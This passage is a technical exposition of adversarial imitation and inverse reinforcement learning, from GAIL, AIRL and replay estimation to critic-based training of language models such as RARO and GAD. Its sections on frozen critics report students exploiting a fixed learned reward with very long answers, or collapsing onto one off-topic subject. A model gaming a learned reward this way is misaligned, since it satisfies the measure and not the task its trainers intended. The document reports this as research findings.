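The discriminator correctly gives the backward move no reward, but the detour still pays because it lets the learner repeat a rewarded move.

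The remedy is to continue the episode in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for that state. Kostrikov and colleagues add an input that is 1 in this state and 0 elsewhere. In the example, the expert reaches the absorbing state earlier, so the discriminator gives that state a reward of 0.70 per step. The total return becomes 70.0 for the expert's route and 69.0 for the detour. All occupancy measures again sum to the same value, as the theory requires.

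Kostrikov and colleagues also showed that a learner can improve with a positive reward even when it isn't imitating anyone. On Hopper, where an episode ends if the body falls, they replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs ½, so the learner received the same reward at every step. Without using any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's return and outperformed behavioural cloning. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same form of reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, while their method with the absorbing state learned to imitate the demonstrations.

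Other reward formulas can encourage the learner to end the episode early. The reward log(1 − D) does so because it is always negative. The reward log(1 − D) − log D can have either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so it can have the same effect.

Orsini and colleagues compared these formulas on five tasks in which better behaviour usually makes episodes longer. GAIL's reward performed much better than the others without an absorbing state, but this advantage disappeared with one. This suggests that much of the learning had come from the sign of the reward. The same bias may have helped GAIL on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid in 2016. It cannot explain GAIL's large advantage on HalfCheetah, where episodes almost always have a fixed length.

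Methods without a separate discriminator must also handle the end of an episode carefully. Al-Hafez and colleagues built a small task in which a point must reach a target and the episode ends if it enters a forbidden area. IQ-Learn reached the target consistently only when they gave the state after the end its full discounted value, as in LS-IQ. They calculate this value with a formula, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that a formula made training much less stable, so they estimated the value step by step.

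### Luck in the demonstrations

A penalty on the reward can keep a learner from fitting its data too closely, but it cannot separate the parts of the data that are due to chance from the rest. Swamy and colleagues show that this matters even for an expert whose actions are completely predictable.

In a simplified version of their example, an episode has 100 steps. At the first step the expert always takes action A, which leads with equal probability to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step or a bad state that gives none. Action B always leads to the bad state. The agent then stays in the state it reaches. In 100 demonstrations, the expert happens to land in the bad state 55 times.

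Behavioural cloning copies action A, which matches the expert exactly. Suppose instead that an adversarial learner can use any cost between −1 and 1 and has no entropy term. If it always takes action A, the absolute differences in occupancy sum to 9.9, because it spends too little time in the bad state. If it takes action B one time in ten, the sum falls to 0.2. The learner therefore sometimes takes B, which the expert never did, and loses about 5 units of return. Adding an entropy term would make this worse, since a mixture of A and B has more entropy than A alone.

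A simulator can provide the missing information, which is what action A leads to on average. Swamy and colleagues propose replay estimation, which trains a cloned policy on half of the demonstrations and runs it many times in a simulator. In the example, 10,000 simulated episodes would estimate the frequency of the bad state to within about half a percentage point. The adversarial learner then matches these smoother frequencies instead of the recorded ones.

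In larger tasks the clone is not reliable everywhere, so the method gives each state a trust score M between 0 and 1. The weight of step t in an episode is the product

w = M(s₁) M(s₂) … M(sₜ),

because one unreliable action early on can make all later states unrepresentative. The estimate of the expert's expected cost is then the simulated average of wc plus the average of (1 − w)c over the other half of the demonstrations. One of the practical trust scores trains several clones and falls as their largest disagreement grows.

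For a deterministic expert in a tabular environment with T steps, the worst-case gaps, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of states, are

cloning: T²/N,  matching the recordings: T/√N,  replay estimation: the smaller of T^(3/2)/N and T/√N.

With T = 100 and 1,000 demonstrations, these are 10, 3.2 and 1. The improvement comes from knowing the environment and assuming the expert is deterministic. Replay estimation does not correct the expert's own mistakes, since the clone repeats them.

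Swamy and colleagues tested replay estimation on simulated control tasks, some with random disturbances. It performed almost as well as the expert on a task where ordinary matching made almost no progress. Their matching algorithm already included a gradient penalty on the discriminator, so smoothing the cost was evidently not enough without a better estimate of the expert's behaviour.

### Reusing the learned reward

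Some people want the reward itself, for instance to train a robot with a different body. GAIL's cost is unsuitable for this. Without an entropy term, when the policy matches the expert perfectly, the cost is −log 2 on every state-action pair that the expert visits. On pairs that the expert never visits, the discriminator D then does not affect the objective and can take any value. A new agent trained on this cost would have no reason to prefer one of the expert's actions to another, and the arbitrary values elsewhere might lead it away from all of them.

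AIRL, the method that Fu and colleagues introduced, changes the form of the discriminator. They apply the formula that Finn and colleagues used for trajectories to single state-action pairs:

D(s,a) = π(a|s) / ( π(a|s) + exp(−c(s,a)) ).

At a perfect match D is still ½, but this now requires c(s,a) = −log π_E(a|s), which does contain information about the expert.

That cost is still a poor guide in a new environment, because it rewards the expert's old actions even where they no longer lead to the goal. Fu and colleagues therefore split the cost into two learned functions of the state:

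c(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The part with h can absorb the long-term value of moving from one state to another, which depends on the environment. After training, h is discarded and the new agent is trained on g alone.

The function g provably equals the true cost up to a constant under three conditions. Transitions must be deterministic, and the true cost must depend only on the state. All states must also be connected through a chain of links, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The cleaning robot meets the first and third conditions but not the second, since no state-only cost explains its expert. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state makes it portable, but also made the learner misjudge how often to leave the hall.

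In random environments with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when it was restricted to rewards that depend only on the state. A new agent trained on this reward behaved optimally after Fu and colleagues changed the transition probabilities. With rewards that also depended on actions, the new agent was only slightly better than random.

AIRL was also trained on a four-legged walking body, whose two front legs were then shrunk and disabled. Retraining with the state-only reward made the changed body turn round and crawl forward, with a return of 130. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the learned reward was useful but far from perfect. GAIL's policy from the original body did not move the changed body forward at all.

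These gains did not extend to ordinary imitation. Fu and colleagues found almost no difference between AIRL and GAIL when the environment stayed the same. Orsini and colleagues found that the h term had little effect on performance. They also found that including π in the discriminator significantly reduced performance, mostly because it worked badly with an algorithm that reuses old data.

Cao and colleagues count how much of a reward one can recover from a policy. With n states and k actions, a cost function has nk values. A policy determines only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state sum to 1, so n values remain free. For the robot, the expert's behaviour fixes two of the four degrees of freedom in the costs. A strictly convex penalty such as ½ Σ c² would select a single cost function from those that fit, but it selects the smallest, which need not be the true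 one.

A second environment can supply the missing information. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states when this fails. The cost remains ambiguous if there are non-constant functions u and w of the state such that, for every state and action,

u(s) − γ E[u(s′)] = w(s) − γ′ E′[w(s′)],

where γ′ and E′ refer to the second environment. Both sides are then the same change to the cost, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged in both places.

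Suppose we observe the robot's expert once with a normal kitchen door and once with the sticky one. The discount factor is the same in both cases, so the equations for staying in each room give u = w. The equation for leaving the kitchen then implies that u has the same value in both rooms. Together, the two sets of behaviour determine the cost up to a constant, though neither does alone. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies such problems with several experts.

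This requires knowing the entropy weight and the expert's exact action probabilities in both environments, and the cost must be the same in both. With few demonstrations, errors in the estimated probabilities carry over to the estimated cost.

### Several agents

When several agents act together, a learner can match the expert perfectly and still be easy to exploit. The usual standard for an expert group is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The Nash gap of a learned group is the most that any one agent could gain by doing so.

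Two shops may keep their prices high because each would answer a price cut with a deeper one. Neither ever cuts its price, so recordings of them don't show how either would respond to a cut. A pair of learners can copy the recordings exactly without learning that response, and a competitor can then undercut either of them at no risk.

No choice of ψ can prevent this, because the learner and the expert both have zero occupancy in the states that follow a price cut, so the mismatch there is zero whatever the learner would do. Bergerault and colleagues show that an exact match to the expert's state-action occupancy recovers the equilibrium if the expert visits every state. Matching only the state occupancy is not enough, even when the expert visits every state. In one of their games, the expert earns an average of 2/3 per step and a learner with identical state frequencies earns −1, which makes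 the Nash gap at least 167 at γ = 0.99.

Full coverage does not make approximate matching safe either. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which the expert reaches one important state very rarely. A learner that errs only in that state can have an arbitrarily small average error, yet the other agent's best response changes in every state. They also show that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given mismatch is, in general, at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even if the game's rules and rewards are known.

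Their positive result applies when each agent's expert policy is its best choice whatever the others do. If n agents have an average error of at most ε in their action probabilities, the Nash gap is at most

2nε / (1−γ)².

With two agents, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the gap is 4, while the largest possible gap is 20. For other games, the bound has an extra term that measures how sharply the best responses change when an agent's behaviour changes slightly. Bergerault and colleagues suggest that entropy regularisation can reduce this sensitivity, but it acts on the policies, not the reward.

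Another remedy is to collect the missing information during training. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes two interactive algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, that can minimise the Nash gap. Both algorithms need more than the fixed set of recordings that Ho and Ermon assumed.

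## Does the method carry over to language models?

A language model is also a policy. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning, because it trains the model to predict each next token in a set of good answers.

### Text as a decision process

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token, so it is deterministic and known. Different texts never lead to the same state, so matching the expert's occupancy measure means giving each text the same probability as the expert does. We can therefore treat a whole answer y to a prompt x as one action with cost c(x,y).

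Entropy is a poor regulariser for text because the most random policy writes gibberish. Most methods instead penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. If this penalty has weight τ, the best policy for a cost c is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(−c(x,y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The penalty pulls the learner towards a model that already writes sensible text.

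When transitions are deterministic, as they are in text generation, inverse reinforcement learning with an unrestricted cost is equivalent to maximum likelihood, and therefore to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Beyond Imitation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from IQ-Learn, whose reduced objective equals the SFT objective when there is no discounting. A fine-tuned model therefore already contains an implicit reward for every token.

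However, *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives a computational reason to train against a critic, the usual name for the discriminator in this literature. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, but demonstrations often contain only answers. The likelihood of an answer is then a sum over every trace that could lead to it, which is far too large to compute. The gradient for the cost depends on only two averages, one over expert answers and one over answers sampled from the model, so an adversarial game can approximate maximum likelihood without the sum.

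### Supervised fine-tuning with a squared penalty

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the offline version of IQ-Learn as an extension of SFT. In terms of costs, it minimises the average over recorded tokens of

−log π(a|s) + λ c(s,a)², with c(s,a) = −log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′).

The first term is the SFT loss, so λ = 0 gives plain SFT. The second is IQ-Learn's squared penalty on the implied cost, and it ties each token's probability to the values of the text before and after it.

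In theory, this penalty does not prevent memorisation. Suppose each recorded state has only one recorded continuation, and the model can store every state separately. The model can then give each recorded token a probability of 1 and set V to zero in every recorded state, which brings both terms to their minimum of zero for any λ. Any protection against memorisation has to come from the penalty's effect on a network that shares its weights between texts.

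In the experiments, the penalty reduced overfitting. On small subsets of XSUM, a dataset of news summaries, SFT's scores fell as training went on, but the penalised model's scores did not. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT did not reduce overfitting to a comparable degree.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also varied λ on English-to-German translation, with 285 million training examples. The test BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 32.3 with λ = 0, 34.8 with λ = 0.05 and 33.7 with λ = 1, and values in between gave about 34.4 to 35.7. Most of the gain came from having any penalty. The method also brought small gains on school maths problems and summaries of Reddit posts, and its outputs were more varied.

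GAIL was much harder to use. With the smaller T5 models, it had to start from a model already trained by SFT, and on XSUM it also needed the SFT loss during training. Wulfmeier and colleagues found it very hard to stabilise with the PaLM 2 model. The sign of the reward again caused problems, because a language model can end its own episode. Negative rewards can teach it to stop at once, while positive rewards often made it write up to the length limit. GAIL was also slower. On the smallest T5 model, an update took 451 milliseconds and sampling new text took another 443, compared with 196 for an offline IQ-Learn update and 189 for SFT.

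In a version of IQ-Learn that can train on the model's own samples, doing so improved accuracy only slightly but made the outputs more diverse. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that such training helps less in text because a model can't delete a wrong token. In a toy task, it raised the agent's success rate by more than 11% when mistakes could be undone, but made much less difference when they were permanent. A model that reasons before answering can partly make up for this by writing a correction. Cai and colleagues' model did this on number puzzles, trying another combination when one was too high.

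### Critics that replace a verifier

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually relies on a verifier, a program that checks answers. Several recent methods train a critic on demonstrations instead. They update the policy with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

In Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. The critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's answer to the same question, then judges which is the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and a smaller reward for a tie. A KL penalty limits how far the model moves, and a replay buffer of past answers keeps the critic from forgetting old mistakes. On maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO scored 41.3%, compared with 35.7% for SFT. Removing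 the replay buffer eliminated the gain (35.4%), and removing pairwise comparison eliminated most of it (36.9%).

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate critic that scores one answer at a time, without its reasoning trace. The reward is 1 − D, the critic's probability that the answer came from the reference set. The method adds a KL penalty and skips most critic updates when the critic becomes too accurate. For the hardest task, it also replays old answers and computes rewards with a slowly moving average of the critic's weights.

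With an ideal critic, an answer that never appears among the references gets a reward only 0.5 lower than a well-matched one. The KL penalty could therefore preserve such answers, but only if its weight, τ, were large. With τ = 1, the lower reward multiplies an answer's probability by 0.61. With τ = 0.02, the value Bou and colleagues used for multiplication, the factor is about 10⁻¹¹. GRPO makes the factor even smaller because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 here.

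*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) starts from demonstrations that include reasoning. Its critic rates tokens, and the reward is the average log-odds that they belong to good reasoning. To keep the critic from just recognising the expert's style, the method adds corrupted expert traces as bad examples. It also counts the model's own traces as good when their final answer matches the expert's. If the expert's answers are correct, this labelling is close to a verifier, which gives the method an advantage over SFT that has little to do with the critic.

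The table gives scores in per cent. The last column shows reinforcement learning with a verifier.

| Study and task | SFT | Learned critic | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, number puzzles | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Cai and colleagues, maths (7 billion parameters) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Bou and colleagues, four-digit multiplication | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Bou and colleagues, number puzzles in code | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
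| Bou and colleagues, chemical formulas | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |
| Fanconi and colleagues, school maths (Qwen2.5-7B) | 70.1 | 85.8 | – |
| Fanconi and colleagues, mixed exam questions (Llama3.1-8B) | 47.2 | 43.3 | – |

The best of Fanconi and colleagues' three reward versions beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Rewarding every token was risky, and on school maths it reduced the Qwen model's score to 38.4%. A critic that judged only the end of the trace gave the 85.8% in the table.

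These gains are weak evidence of less overfitting. In the first five rows, the SFT models learned to answer directly, while the others learned to reason first. Where direct answers worked well, as with chemical formulas, SFT beat even the verifier. Cai and colleagues also tried SFT on reasoning that the base model had written to fit the expert's answers. This scored 48.6% on maths with the 7-billion-parameter model, so reasoning accounts for some, but probably not all, of RARO's lead.

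Overfitting may be harmless when each question has one correct answer. A critic that has memorised the reference answers gives a high reward to the correct answer and a low reward to any other answer, as a verifier would. Bou and colleagues' model was trained on each multiplication problem about 19 times, so its critic could have memorised the products. The policy still had to learn a way of multiplying that worked on new numbers.

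Open-ended writing is a harder test, because a critic that memorised the references would reject other good answers. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for medical grant proposals from their titles. For new titles, five language models tried to pick out the generated abstract from a pair containing one real and one generated abstract. They wrongly picked the real one 35% of the time, compared with 4% for the SFT model. Human experts were fooled 55% of the time, but they had already been fooled 44% of the time before this training. In Cai and colleagues' poetry task, the win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 5.9% with SFT to 25.0%.

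A critic may also learn to reward the style of the demonstrations but not their correctness. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair programs, using human repairs as demonstrations. With the critic's reward alone, the model learned to make small, human-like edits, but its accuracy did not improve. Multiplying this reward by the result of the program's tests raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

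### Imitating a model through its outputs

The expert can be another language model. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher, and often only the teacher's text is available, not its token probabilities. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained students on about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat. Their method, GAD, trains the critic to score the teacher's answer above the student's for the same prompt, and the student's reward is the critic's score for its answer. The student and critic first warm up on the teacher's answers, and a KL penalty with weight 0.001 limits later changes.

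GPT-4o graded the results on a scale where 50 means equal to a reference answer. Across five students and four test sets, GAD scored 0.5 to 2.2 points above SFT. Human raters also preferred it in most comparisons. However, its answers were longer, and a grader may favour longer answers. For the 7-billion-parameter student, they averaged 414 tokens on the main test set, compared with 320 after SFT and 329 for the teacher.

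Ye and colleagues argue that SFT overfits to local patterns, because the SFT student shared more short phrases with the teacher but received lower grades. But they measured this overlap on test prompts, so it shows that the student closely imitated the teacher's wording, not that it memorised the training answers. Pairwise training did help, scoring 48.9 on the main test set with a 3-billion-parameter student, compared with 47.9 for the usual classification loss and 47.5 for SFT.

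*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) compared GAD with SFT again, using three other language models as graders. Depending on the grader, GAD's average gain over SFT was 0.5, 0.1 or 1.9 points for a Qwen student and 1.1, 2.4 or 1.7 points for a Llama student. Replacing half of the student's answers in each critic batch with older ones added another 1.0 to 2.0 points.

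The ideal critic's score for an answer is the logarithm of the teacher's probability of giving it divided by its frequency among the student answers used in training, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose the teacher gives one of two kinds of answer 80% of the time, and the student currently gives it 20% of the time. The reward for that kind is then 2.77 higher than for the other. If half of the critic's student examples are replayed from a time when the student gave each kind equally often, the difference falls to 2.01. Replay therefore makes the critic react less to the student's latest behaviour, but it adds no information about the teacher, so it can't correct for sampling error in the teacher's answers.

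### Frozen and updated critics

Ye and colleagues also trained a critic on the outputs of a fixed student, then froze it and used it as a permanent reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the critic's errors with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the critic kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

This may seem to contradict Ho and Ermon's theorem, in which reinforcement learning on a fixed cost gives the right policy. But that cost has to come from the saddle point, and a critic trained against one student generally provides a different one. If the fixed student is also the reference model, an ideal critic's reward leads to

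π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) × ( p_teacher(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^(1/τ).

This is exactly the teacher's distribution when τ = 1, but when τ = 0.001 the exponent is 1,000 (GRPO's rescaling of the rewards changes the exact number). If the teacher gives one of two answers 60% of the time and the reference model is evenly split, the trained student gives that answer every time. Updating the critic prevents this, because it scores the other answer higher once the student gives the first more than 60% of the time.

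Bou and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a model to write research abstracts. A frozen critic, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each generated abstract with a real one and was told in its prompt that the real abstracts were biomedical. By the end of training, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With an updated critic, almost all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed diverse. This comparison is less direct than Ye and colleagues', because the updated critic was a different model, judged abstracts one at a time and had trained on the references.

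### Has anyone isolated a convex penalty?

Most of these safeguards are not penalties on the reward. The KL term acts on the policy, while replay, skipped updates and pairwise comparison change how the critic trains. Limiting what the critic sees does fit Ho and Ermon's framework, because costs that depend only on chosen features of an answer form a convex set. Damani and colleagues limit the critic this way for story writing, giving it a short description of each story instead of the full text to keep it from relying on differences such as length or formatting.

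None of these studies isolates the effect of a convex reward penalty. Wulfmeier and colleagues come closest, because they compare SFT with and without a squared penalty on the implied cost. But that penalty also links each token to the value of the text that follows, and they have no control that separates the effect of this link from the effect of limiting the size of the cost.
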